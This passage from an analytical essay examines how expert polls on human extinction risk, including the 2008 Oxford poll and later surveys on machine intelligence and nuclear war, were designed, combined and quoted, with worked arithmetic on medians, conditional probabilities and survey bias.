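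Unpacking a category into examples also does not always raise the estimate. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) cites a 2004 experiment in which people judged the chance of death from disease. The estimate fell when the question mentioned pneumonia, an unlikely cause, followed by diabetes, cirrhosis and all other diseases. A weak example seems to make the whole category less convincing. The Oxford form included at least two weak examples, nuclear terrorism and natural pandemics, alongside others that respondents took more seriously.

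*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) offers a rival explanation, deriving the same pattern from random error in recall, regardless of how the event is described. Suppose someone estimates a probability by counting remembered cases and misreads one case in a hundred. An event that occurs in 0.1% of cases will seem, on average, to occur in about 1.1%, because there are far more non-events to mistake for events. Each additional part adds about one percentage point of error, so the sum grows with the number of parts. With only two possible outcomes, the errors cancel on average and the estimates still add up to 100%, as the medical students' did. In its simplest form, this explanation predicts that the rows in the Oxford poll would be inflated but that the list would not affect the overall figure, which was a single judgement, whereas under support theory the list could have raised both the rows and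 the overall figure.

### Availability, optimism and pessimism

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) gave that name to the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Of these, 105 chose the first position for most of the letters. All five are more common in third place, but it is much easier to think of words by their first letter.

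Nobody can recall an example of human extinction. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when an event seems unique, people judge its probability by trying to construct a story leading from the present to it. If no reasonable story comes to mind, they think the event nearly impossible. If they think of several, or of one gripping story, they think it probable. Their paper gives the example of a viewer who thinks an accidental nuclear war more likely after seeing a film about one. This part of the paper is informed speculation, since its experiments all dealt with things that can be counted.

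Later studies extended the idea to real dangers. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) found that people overestimate the frequency of rare causes of death and underestimate that of common ones. Slovic and colleagues add that participants thought homicide killed about as many Americans as strokes did, when strokes killed about 11 times as many. Newspapers also ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on deaths from disease. This coverage may have influenced people's beliefs, or newspapers may have been responding to their readers' interests.

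Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence. They cite geneticists who were at first publicly praised for raising the remote dangers of recombinant DNA, but came to regret it as the stories became more frightening. This availability effect would have raised the Oxford figures for AI and nanotechnology, the subjects of the most alarming lectures. Some of the increase may not be bias, because some listeners presumably heard a good argument that was new to them. The two effects can't be separated using the medians.

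Availability can also make people complacent. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a chapter of the book that the conference launched, Yudkowsky (2008) points out that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because it has never happened. He compares them with residents of flood plains, who tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst possible.

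Yudkowsky mentions a second reason for low estimates, which is that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen. Seven independent events with a 10% chance each give a 52% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9⁷), which is more than most people would guess. Extinction could happen in several ways, so even a respondent who judged each hazard perfectly might have given too low a total.

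Most of the evidence for optimism in *Facts vs. Fears* concerns people's views of themselves. The great majority believe that they drive better than average and are more likely than average to live past 80. Slovic and colleagues suggest that experience misleads them, because a bad driver makes trip after trip without an accident and takes this as proof of skill. Nobody can expect to be an exception to human extinction, but everybody has the same kind of record to go on, a lifetime in which the world didn't end. The 2008 conference may also have attracted pessimists, and taking the median doesn't correct for a bias that most participants share. Neither the direction nor the size of that bias is known.

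### Adding up the hazards

Readers of the table often want to know whether its parts match its total. The simplest test is to add the eight extinction medians, in percentages:

5 + 5 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 17.58

This would be the right method for a single person who meant each figure as the chance that this hazard, and no other, finishes humanity off. Humanity can die out only once, so such chances add. A person might instead have judged each hazard as if it were the only one. Simple addition would then count some futures twice, namely those in which two hazards would each have been enough. If the hazards are independent, the right method is to multiply the chances of surviving each one:

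0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997 ≈ 0.836

The chance of extinction is then 1 − 0.836, or about 16.4%.

This figure still includes nuclear war twice, because the row for all wars already covers it. Leaving out the separate 1% for nuclear war raises the product to about 0.844 and lowers the risk to 15.6%. The overlap could be larger. If every war that killed everyone involved nuclear weapons, engineered germs or nanotechnology, the 4% for wars would add nothing to the other seven rows, which combine to about 12.9%.

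The overall median is 19%, which is between 1.4 and about 6 percentage points higher than these results. The nine figures are medians, each from its own question, and the median respondent on AI need not be the median respondent on anything else. The gap is therefore not a reliable measure of the risk that respondents saw in hazards missing from the list, such as climate change or unknown threats. It could reasonably be read that way if one person had given all nine figures.

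### Why medians do not add

Take three respondents who each worry about a different hazard and consider the others harmless:

| Respondent | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Second | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Third | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Median | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Every hazard has a median of zero, but the median total is 10%. Nobody in the group sees any risk outside the three named hazards, so the gap of ten percentage points exists only because they disagree about which hazard poses the risk. People at a conference that mixed astronomers, virologists and arms-control experts may well have disagreed in this way.

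The medians can also add up to more than each person's total. If each of the three instead put 10% on two of the hazards and 0% on the third, and each chose a different hazard for the 0%, every hazard would have a median of 10%. The medians would add up to 30%, although each person's total was 20%.

Unlike medians, the means for the separate hazards always add up to the mean total if everyone answers every question and each person's own figures add up. In the table above, each of the three hazards has a mean of 3.33%, and the mean total is 10%. If Sandberg and Bostrom had also printed means, and few answers had been left blank, a gap between the sum of the parts and the total would have suggested that some respondents' own figures didn't add up.

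For the same reason, the table can't show whether unpacking bias occurred. The bias should make a person's separate estimates add up to more than their total. The Oxford medians add up to less than the total, but this doesn't show that respondents avoided the bias. Suppose three people each put 6% on two hazards that don't overlap, choose hazards that neither of the others chose, and give a total of 10%. Each person's estimates add up to 12%, two points more than their total, yet all six hazards have a median of zero, far below the median total of 10%. Conversely, the consistent respondents whose medians added up to 30% would look badly biased.

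Finding out would require the completed forms, to compare each person's eight estimates with their total. The grey dots in the report's appendix don't allow this comparison, because nothing links one person's dots across the plots. Even the forms would not show whether the list had raised the totals. To test that, the organisers would have had to give some randomly chosen participants a form with only the overall question.

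### Ratios and rankings

Division causes the same trouble. For any one person, the chance of extinction *given* that a nuclear war kills at least a billion people is the chance of extinction divided by the chance of a billion deaths, since extinction includes a billion deaths. The medians for nuclear war are 1% and 10%, so it is natural to conclude that the typical respondent gave such a war a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone else too. These two invented groups both have medians of 1% and 10%:

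| Respondent | A billion or more deaths | Extinction | Extinction, given a billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group one, first | 2% | 1% | 50% |
| Group one, second | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Group one, third | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| **Group one, median** | **10%** | **1%** | **50%** |
| Group two, first | 5% | 4% | 80% |
| Group two, second | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Group two, third | 50% | 1% | 2% |
| **Group two, median** | **10%** | **1%** | **2%** |

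The typical member of the first group thinks a nuclear war on this scale is as likely as not to end humanity, while the typical member of the second thinks that very unlikely. Nobody in either group holds the one-in-ten estimate produced by dividing the medians.

The medians don't show how most respondents ranked the hazards. In the Oxford table, the median for extinction is 5% for AI and 1% for nuclear war. Three people could produce those medians by answering 0%, 5% and 10% for AI and, in the same order, 1%, 6% and 0% for nuclear war. Two of the three would then have thought nuclear war more likely than AI to cause extinction.

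## Polls on single hazards, 2011 to 2018: machine intelligence and nuclear war

Readers of the 2008 poll cannot tell how much the answers reflect doubt that a superintelligent machine would exist and how much they reflect confidence that it would be safe. Later pollsters asked about one hazard at a time, so they had room to ask what would happen if a particular event occurred.

Three polls on single hazards took place between 2011 and 2018, two on machine intelligence and one on nuclear war and food shortages. They record what small groups of people thought at the time, so they shouldn't be quoted as current expert opinion. They matter here because writers have put their percentages next to the 2008 ones, although the questions were different.

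### The 2011 machine intelligence survey

On 16 January 2011, the Future of Humanity Institute handed out a paper form at its Winter Intelligence conference on machine intelligence. In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) report 35 completed forms and a response rate of about 41%. They had given neither figure for the 2008 poll. Eight respondents worked in AI or robotics, eight in computer science or engineering, and six in philosophy. The rest came from other fields, including neuroscience, literature and business. Most had already thought about the subject. They averaged 3.75 on a five-point scale of earlier interest, close to the level for people with a minor research focus on it.

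The form defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can stand in for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. The medians were 2028, 2050 and 2150. For the 50% date, the middle half of the answers ran from 2040 to 2080, and the latest was 3050. Two people's answers implied it would never happen.

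Another question asked how good or bad the "ultimate consequences" would be. Respondents divided their probability among five outcomes: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and "extremely bad/existential catastrophe". The answers had two peaks, one at each extreme. Sandberg and Bostrom found that many individuals put a lot of weight on both extremes, so the peaks did not come only from a split between optimists and pessimists. These respondents expected the machine to have extreme consequences but did not know whether they would be good or bad. The report shows the result only in a chart, so there is no printed figure to compare with the 5% median for AI in 2008.

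Philosophers, AI researchers and the other groups did not differ significantly in their answers. But each group had only six or eight people, so only a very large difference would have been statistically significant.

The form also included a question on whether IBM's Watson computer would beat the human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Respondents gave it a median 64.5% chance, and Watson won within a month. Polls of this kind rarely include a question that can be checked so soon. The result is mildly to the respondents' credit, but it is very weak evidence of how well they judge events 40 years away.

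Sandberg and Bostrom advise "a large grain of salt" this time, citing the small number of replies, the simple design, and visiting groups whose members probably shared opinions. Sandberg, blogging as Anders3 (2011), wrote in *When will we get our robot overlords?* that a small study of a self-selected group "doesn't prove anything in particular". AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey*, a later review by a research group that collects forecasts about AI, adds that a conference on the effects of AI attracts people who expect large effects soon. The attendees probably gave earlier dates than equally expert people elsewhere would have.

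### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) cites an earlier poll of computer scientists, which the AI pioneer Donald Michie described in 1973. It had 67 British and American respondents. Of those who answered a question about machines ultimately taking over human affairs, about half thought the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

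Müller and Bostrom wanted a broader sample than one conference could supply, so in 2012 and 2013 they sent a short online questionnaire, and then two reminders, to about 550 people in four groups. Much as in 2011, one question asked for the probability of each of five long-run outcomes. The last column gives the mean probability for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Existential catastrophe (mean) |
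|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI: a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 18% |
| AGI: two 2012 conferences in Oxford on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 65% | 24% |
| EETN: the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 6% |
| TOP100: the 100 most cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 29% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 18% |

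The first two groups were conference audiences. Müller had organised the Thessaloniki meeting, and he and Bostrom had organised or hosted the ones in Oxford, so the attendees knew who was asking. Müller and Bostrom assume most members of the other two groups did not, and think this explains the difference in response rates.

The conference audiences' greater readiness to reply also raised the overall figure considerably. They supplied 115 of the 170 replies and gave existential catastrophe about 22% on average, against about 7% for the two technical groups. If everybody had replied, and the non-respondents had answered like the rest of their own group, the overall mean would have been about 12%, roughly a third lower than the reported 18%. The same calculation with the actual numbers of replies gives 17%, and rounding or skipped questions could explain the one-point difference.

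The lower figure is not necessarily the right one. The technical groups knew more about building AI systems, but many of their members may never have thought about existential catastrophe. The conference audiences were not uniformly excited about AI either, and people who doubt that machine intelligence is coming can still think it would be dangerous. Müller and Bostrom describe the Thessaloniki participants as often critical of claims that progress would be easy, yet this group gave catastrophe more than twice the probability that the most cited authors did.

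People who reject the whole idea of machine intelligence were probably the least likely to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker in Thessaloniki, refused to fill in "such a biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. To find out what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random and pressed them by personal email. Three answered. Their dates for the arrival of machine intelligence were not generally later than everyone else's, but three people are too few to support a conclusion. The published comparison also covers only dates, so it doesn't show whether non-respondents were less worried about the consequences.

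The funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, considered the group of most cited authors the only sample that avoided the main problems it saw in earlier surveys of this kind, such as choosing people because they had attended a certain event. On that view, the relevant mean is that group's 8%, which comes from 29 people.

The answer format may also have affected the results. The five probabilities had to add up to 100%, so a respondent with no opinion who split them equally would have put 20% on existential catastrophe, which they would have had no particular reason to do if asked for that probability alone. The overall means, from best outcome to worst, were 24%, 28%, 17%, 13% and 18%, fairly close to an even split. The technical groups clearly did not divide their answers evenly, but some people in the other groups may have.

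### Conditional and unconditional questions

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence "will at some point exist". They defined it as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The 18% is therefore conditional on such a machine existing. The 5% for AI in the 2008 poll was unconditional, so it already included the possibility that nobody builds one.

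For any one person, the two are related by a multiplication:

chance of catastrophe from the machine = chance that it arrives × chance of catastrophe if it arrives

A respondent might give catastrophe an 18% chance if the machine arrives. If this person thinks there is a 25% chance that the machine will ever arrive, the overall risk is 0.25 × 0.18, or 4.5%. If they put the chance of arrival at 90%, the overall risk is 16.2%.

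Even this result is not what the 2008 poll measured, because that poll had a deadline of 2100 and counted only extinction. Müller and Bostrom asked about the long run and about existential catastrophe, which people might survive. So suppose that the respondent gives the machine a 70% chance of arriving by 2100. If it arrives by then and causes a catastrophe, there is an 80% chance that this happens before the deadline, and a 50% chance that it kills everyone. The chance of extinction by 2100 is then:

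0.70 × 0.18 × 0.80 × 0.50 ≈ 0.05

The result is 5%, the same as the 2008 median. The 70%, 80% and 50% are invented, but they show that someone could give both answers without changing their mind, so the difference between 5% and 18% is not evidence that experts became more worried between the two polls.

Most of Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought such a machine would very likely be built. Their median year for a 90% chance of it was 2075, excluding 28 people who answered "never" at that confidence level. Multiplying the 18% by a typical respondent's probability that the machine is built would therefore lower it only a little. The missing deadline and the broader outcome could matter more, as could comparing a mean (the 18%) with a median (the 5%).

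Multiplying the group's mean for catastrophe by its median for arrival would also be wrong, as combining medians was earlier, because the people who expect the machine soonest may be the most worried about it, or the least. Müller and Bostrom put the anonymised answers online, so a reader who wants an unconditional figure can at least start from each person's own numbers.

Some respondents disliked having to assume that the machine would exist. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a page of participants' remarks, Tom Ziemke objects that the form tries to make "non-believers" accept the machine's future existence, and says this could make their answers very difficult to interpret. A respondent who gives the machine a 1% chance of existing, and a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does, sees an overall risk of only 0.5% but appears in the results as one of the most alarmed.

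The argument for a conditional question is that sceptics and enthusiasts can compare their views on the danger of machine intelligence even if they disagree about its arrival. A single unconditional number doesn't show which of the two they disagree about. The format has lasted, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* used almost the same wording with machine-learning researchers. The resulting figure is misleading when people quote it without the assumption that machine intelligence arrives.

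An early example is a 2011 forum thread titled *Sandberg, A. and Bostrom, N. (2011): Machine Intelligence Survey*, where a commenter gave 33% as the survey's chance of an "extremely bad outcome" and put it next to the 5% from 2008, as though the two polls had measured the same thing. (The commenter may have read the 33% off the chart, since the report's text gives no such number.) McAleese (2022) explains in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that the risk this century depends on both whether machine intelligence arrives and what happens afterwards, but a summary table in the same paper lists Müller and Bostrom's 18% together with the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% for the 21st century. Only Ord's figure accounts for the chance that machine intelligence doesn't arrive this century.

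### Denkenberger's survey on nuclear war and food

David Denkenberger works on feeding people after disasters that block the sun, such as a nuclear winter, which could last five to ten years. His organisation, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), studies foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms and bacteria that live on natural gas. In 2018, he wanted to know whether money spent on these foods would help the long-term future more than money spent on AI safety, so he needed an estimate of how much a nuclear war would damage that future.

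In *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*, Denkenberger (2018) describes a questionnaire he sent to 31 researchers on global catastrophic risk. Seven replied, including Denkenberger. On average, they thought a full-scale nuclear war would reduce humanity's long-term potential by 17%, and a sudden loss of 10% of the world's food production would reduce it by 5%. A war between India and Pakistan could cause a food loss of that size, as could an eruption like the one that led to the "year without a summer" in 1816.

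"Reduction in potential" is the average loss of civilisation's future potential across the possible outcomes of a catastrophe, weighted by how likely each one is. It is not a death toll or a chance of extinction. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) reprints the questionnaire, which starts from the idea that civilisation could spread to the galaxy and possibly beyond. The questionnaire lists ways in which a catastrophe could spoil this. Humanity might die out, or lose industry or even cities and never rebuild them. Survivors might also have worse values, which could make later catastrophes more likely or end up built into a powerful AI.

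Suppose a respondent thinks that a nuclear war would have a 10% chance of ending civilisation for good, a 35% chance of making the long-term future 20% less valuable, and otherwise no lasting effect. The expected loss is 0.10 × 100% plus 0.35 × 20%, or 17%. Another respondent could reach 17% while being certain that the war would not cause extinction.

The 17% is also conditional, in this case on the war happening. The 2008 median of 1% for extinction through nuclear war accounted for the chance that no such war happens. If a respondent gave that war a 20% chance of happening this century, a 17% loss would become an expected loss of 3.4%, which is still a loss of potential, not a probability of extinction.

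With only seven answers, one person who moves from 20% to 90% raises the mean by ten points. A mean of 17% could come from seven answers of 17% or from six of 5% and one of 89%. High answers evidently pulled the means up. Denkenberger's own estimates tended to be near the median, and he notes that the means made his project look more cost-effective than his own figures did.

### From eight answers to a published model

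When Denkenberger and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2022, they reported eight replies from 32 people, and the means had risen from 17% to 42% for nuclear war and from 5% to 13% for the food shortfall. Adding one reply to the earlier seven can't explain the rise for nuclear war, because the new respondent would have had to answer 217% (8 × 42 − 7 × 17). Either some of the earlier answers changed too, or the team calculated the means differently.

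The answers entered a Monte Carlo model, a computer simulation that repeats a calculation thousands of times with different inputs. In each of 32,000 runs, the program picked one of the survey answers at random and combined it with random values for the other inputs, such as the yearly chance of war. A second version of the model used the judgement of one person, Sandberg, who was also an author of the paper. These are the mean values of the main inputs:

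| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scale nuclear war, chance per year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Loss of potential if it happens | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that research on foods would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| 10% food shortfall, chance per year | 3% | 0.9% |
| Loss of potential if it happens | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of that loss that research on foods would prevent | 30% | 30% |

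In the survey version, the losses and the preventable shares come from the questionnaire, but the yearly chances do not. The result depends heavily on these answers. Multiplying the means gives a rough gain, for each year of being prepared, of about 0.08% of humanity's potential for nuclear war (0.6% × 42% × 30%) and about 0.12% for food shortfalls (3% × 13% × 30%). The total of 0.2% matches the paper's own mean for the gain from preparing a year sooner. In Sandberg's version, the gain is 0.008%, about 25 times smaller.

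The food shortfall, the lesser disaster, therefore contributes more than half of the benefit in the survey version. Denkenberger and colleagues found that this version's results were most sensitive to the estimated loss of potential from such a shortfall. The eight survey estimates of that loss ranged from 0.03% to 40%.

The paper nonetheless reports high confidence in its conclusion. The survey version gives an 84% chance that the hundred-millionth dollar spent on these foods would do more good than an extra dollar spent on AI safety, and Sandberg's version gives 93%. Sandberg's figure is higher because his ranges are narrower, even though he thought the disasters would do far less damage. The authors also warn that uncertainty about the model itself, and about predicting the distant future at all, greatly reduces their overall confidence.

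Four of the survey's eight respondents were affiliated with ALLFED, and two of those four co-wrote the paper. The authors expect such people to overestimate both the damage from nuclear war and the value of the foods. They add that the wording was biased in the same direction, since asking about a "reduction" assumes there is one. They kept the answers because they thought eight opinions were better than only their own, and they recommend the Delphi method for future work.

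Three outside reviewers, Bates, Hanea and Janzwood, evaluated *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* for The Unjournal, a project that publishes evaluations of research. Taylor (2023) summarises their ratings in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*. Alex Bates, a specialist in cost-effectiveness analysis, criticises the survey most sharply. Bates accepts that uncertainty about the far future is unavoidable, but calls the survey a major source of "avoidable uncertainty" and sees a good case for running it again with a broader panel. Bates also suggests repeating the analysis without the answers from the authors and other researchers linked to ALLFED, which would have left four. Scott Janzwood, a political scientist and a friend of Sandberg's, is more forgiving. Janzwood argues that people who know a subject well enough to analyse it in depth usually have a stake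 in it, and the authors had disclosed theirs.

Bates also objected to treating Sandberg's version as independent support, because it was in effect another survey with a single respondent, who had probably seen his co-authors' results before choosing his own numbers. In *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2023) reply that nobody had shown Sandberg the survey version's inputs. But they grant that, in such a small field, a few well-known early works could have anchored everyone's estimates. Their example is the 2008 survey that Sandberg had written up with Bostrom. They did not take up the suggestion to drop the ALLFED answers.

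## How the 19% figure was quoted and assessed up to 2020

Between 2013 and 2020, writers on existential risk cited the 2008 poll in a philosophy article, a foundation's report on global dangers, a paper on biosecurity and a review of estimation methods. Most copied the numbers correctly, but they were less careful with its warnings, and some used the poll to support estimates of things it did not cover.

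### Bostrom's footnote

In the first note of *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (*Global Policy*, 2013), Bostrom cites "one informal poll" with a median of 19% for human extinction by the end of the century, and warns that the respondents' views may not represent those of the wider expert community. The number, outcome and date match the original. But Bostrom calls the respondents "mainly academic experts", while Sandberg and Bostrom had called them only participants. As an organiser of the conference, Bostrom may well have known who filled in the forms, but readers can't check the description, and anyone who paid the fee could register for the conference.

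The note supports Bostrom's statement in the main text that estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century are "fairly typical" among people who have examined the issue. He adds that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement and that the most reasonable figure might be substantially higher or lower. The poll asked only about extinction, which is narrower than existential catastrophe, so citing it for total existential risk probably doesn't exaggerate what respondents believed. The word "typical" is harder to justify, because the note gives only one other figure.

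That figure comes from the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year. Over a century this comes to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, explain that Nicholas Stern needed a discount rate, the rate at which economists reduce the value of future benefits, and chose the highest rate he thought might be justified. Aird (2020) leaves the figure out of his database because Stern did not mean it as an estimate. The lower end of "10–20%" is therefore based on an economist's working assumption, and the upper end on the Oxford poll.

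Bostrom could have cited other people, but their estimates would have widened the range. Aird's database includes a 1996 estimate by the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of extinction at 30% or more over five centuries. If the risk is constant, 30% over five centuries is only about 7% per century.

### Estimates that drew on the poll

In 2015, the Global Challenges Foundation published a report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong on twelve risks to civilisation. They gave unknown risks a 0.1% chance of causing "infinite impact" in the next 100 years, meaning that everyone dies or that civilisation collapses and never recovers. They gave a 5% chance of a lesser disaster that could lead to that outcome. Rowe and Beard point out that the 2008 poll was the only source listed for these numbers. The poll did not ask about unknown risks. A few respondents wrote in "unknowable threats"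 as a hazard, but Sandberg and Bostrom published no probability for them.

Pamlin and Armstrong also listed the poll among their sources on nanotechnology, where they put the chance of infinite impact at 0.01%. The poll's median for extinction through nanotechnology weapons was 5%, or 500 times as high, even though extinction is the narrower outcome. They evidently gave the poll little weight for this estimate, but readers can't tell this from the list of sources.

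Their reference, as Rowe and Beard reproduce it, gives the title as "Global catastrophic risks survey civil wars 98.3". The extra text probably comes from the table's row on wars, which has "civil wars" followed by 98% and 30%. Citation software may have mistaken this text for a journal title and volume number.

Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie made better use of the poll in a 2017 paper on biosecurity. According to Rowe and Beard, they acknowledged its weaknesses and compared its medians for pandemics with estimates made in other ways. In those estimates, the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe was about 1.4 in a million from biological and chemical terrorism, 0.5 in a million from biological warfare, and at most 0.8 in a million from research on dangerous pathogens. Together these come to about 0.025% over 92 years. The poll's median for extinction through an engineered pandemic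 was 2%, about 80 times as high.

The lower estimates also contain guesses. For example, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that a pandemic caused by such research would have a one in ten thousand chance of leading to an existential catastrophe. Rowe and Beard read this figure as deliberately cautious, since the paper argued that even a low estimate of the risk would justify more spending on prevention. The factor of 80 is therefore a poor measure of how wrong the Oxford respondents were, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the method.

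### A cut quotation and a missing date

In their review of estimation methods, Beard and colleagues quote the advice to take the 2008 results with a grain of salt, followed by the list of likely biases. They replace the sentence in between, about blank answers that might have meant zero, with an ellipsis. Rowe and Beard had made the same cut in their 2018 draft of the review.

The ellipsis shows that something was cut, but the missing sentence was the only warning about how the organisers had calculated the medians. It was also the only warning about a bias whose direction is known, since counting some blanks as zeros can lower a median but never raise it. Someone who reads only the shortened quotation would think that all the problems came from the respondents' psychology.

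Aird spotted the other slip, which is that the review's published appendix gives the poll's figures for single hazards without a time frame. Rowe and Beard's draft had dated them "before 2100", as the 2008 report does, so it seems the mistake was made after the draft.

The end date of an estimate makes a large difference. If the yearly risk stayed the same, a 5% chance of extinction through AI by 2100 would grow to about 43% over a thousand years. Someone who gave 5% with no time limit would be far more optimistic than someone who gave 5% by 2100.

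Other polls were misdescribed in the same way. The 2018 draft describes Müller and Bostrom's 18% as the chance that machine intelligence would lead to extinction, although they had asked respondents about existential catastrophe.

One copy of Aird's database has extra columns that convert the overall 19% to 0.23% per year and then to 20.47% per century, assuming that the yearly risk is constant. The arithmetic is correct, but the results can mislead. The poll did not ask whether respondents thought the yearly risk was constant, and many who worried about technologies that didn't yet exist presumably expected it to rise. Using two decimal places also suggests more precision than anyone at the conference claimed.

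### When pooling guesses helps

Beard and colleagues give two reasons why a group's median can improve on one person's guess. If each person has some evidence that points towards the truth, random errors tend to cancel and the shared evidence remains. Personal biases may also cancel if they differ from person to person.

The first idea goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If each person independently has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority in a group of three will be right about 65% of the time, and the majority in a group of 25 about 85%. If each person's chance is only 40%, the majority in the group of 25 will be right just 15% of the time. Rowe and Beard stress that the argument works only if people have some evidence that makes them more likely to be right than wrong, which nobody has been able to test for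 questions about extinction.

The argument also needs independent judgements, which are hard to get at a conference. Statisticians measure how far people's errors go together by their correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everybody makes the same one. If every pair of respondents has the same correlation, the average of n answers is only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

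n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 respondents and a modest correlation of 0.2, the result is 100/20.8, or about 4.8. A thousand respondents would barely raise it, because it can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5. The 0.2 is invented, and nobody has measured the correlation for the Oxford poll. The formula applies strictly to averages, but shared errors affect medians in much the same way.

Hearing the same lectures can make a group more accurate, since everyone who believes a sound lecture moves closer to the truth. But their agreement then adds little evidence beyond the lecturer's own opinion, and if the lecture is wrong, the group's median estimate will be wrong too.

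Beard and colleagues suggest that answering remotely, on an anonymous platform, would partly solve the problem. Researchers in a small field would still influence one another through their published work. Aird gives a similar warning about his whole database, since many of the people in it had probably seen each other's estimates.

Pooling also can't correct for the choice of group. Volunteer forecasters on the website Metaculus answered almost the same question as the Oxford respondents, which was whether no humans would be alive at the start of 2100. Aird notes that in July 2019 their median was 1% and their mean 8%. That median has its own weaknesses, because the site can't reward anybody for correctly predicting extinction and has to ask users to answer in good faith. Still, adding more respondents of the same kind to either group would not have closed the gap between the Oxford median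 of 19% and the Metaculus median of 1%.

Beard and colleagues' warning about combining medians applies to any new estimate built from the other rows, but not to the 19%, because respondents estimated the overall risk directly.

### Structured methods and Baum's reply

Beard and colleagues rate ten methods on a four-point scale from very low to high. Rigour means making good use of the limited evidence, and utility covers a method's credibility and its value for decisions. These are their ratings for the methods that rely on people's judgement:

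| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Simple opinion survey | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Survey weighted by each person's reliability | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction market | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

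The ratings are explicitly informal judgements, and some depend on how the criteria are defined. In the 2018 draft, Rowe and Beard had rated opinion surveys high for how easy their results were to communicate and use. In the published version, the criterion is instead whether the results are credible and help anyone to manage a risk, and surveys rate low. The 19% figure fits both ratings, because it is easy to repeat but gives a government little idea of what to do.

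Weighted surveys score surprisingly badly, given their record elsewhere. In a method developed by Roger Cooke, experts first answer test questions with known or easily checked answers, and the estimates of those who do well count for more in the final result. Several studies have found that this works better than a simple average. However, nobody knows whether experts who do well on the test questions are also better at estimating the chance of extinction.

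Beard and colleagues prefer structured elicitation, and cite a study in which one hour of training in probability noticeably improved people's forecasts. They suggest surveys about AI as a good place to start, because unstructured polls are so common there. They also admit several dangers, such as people toning down an unusual view to keep the peace, or discussion driving the group towards an extreme.

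Structured methods may also fail to produce a number. Rowe and Beard describe a Delphi study of hepatitis C in which the experts' estimates stayed too far apart for consensus. They think such a result would be useful in a field where people often overstate their confidence, because it would show that the experts don't know, though a public health researcher may regard it as a failure.

Seth Baum, the director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, published a reply. Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, goes through the same ten methods and finds that the easier ones generally give worse results, so better estimates will usually cost more. Baum also splits the probability into two parts:

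P(existential catastrophe) = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the chance that an event such as a nuclear war happens, and P₂ is the chance that such an event, if it happens, does enough harm to count as an existential catastrophe. Estimating P₂ means studying how well the survivors would cope, which takes different expertise from estimating the chance of war.

The Oxford form did not separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that it would cause extinction. One respondent could have written 1% for nuclear war because war seemed unlikely, and another because they thought people would probably survive it. A government deciding whether to store food for survivors would learn very little from that number.

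Baum also argues that decisions only sometimes require a probability, and that analysts should start from a real decision about managing a risk. For instance, a government can see that securing nuclear materials is worthwhile without knowing whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 19%.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accept that rigour trades off against ease of use, but reply that the field could easily improve on both. The 2008 poll supports them. As Baum's argument implies, a proper Delphi study would have taken far more effort than a form handed round at a conference, but Sandberg and Bostrom could have added the number of respondents, the number of blanks and the interquartile range in a few lines.

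### Whether to quote the poll

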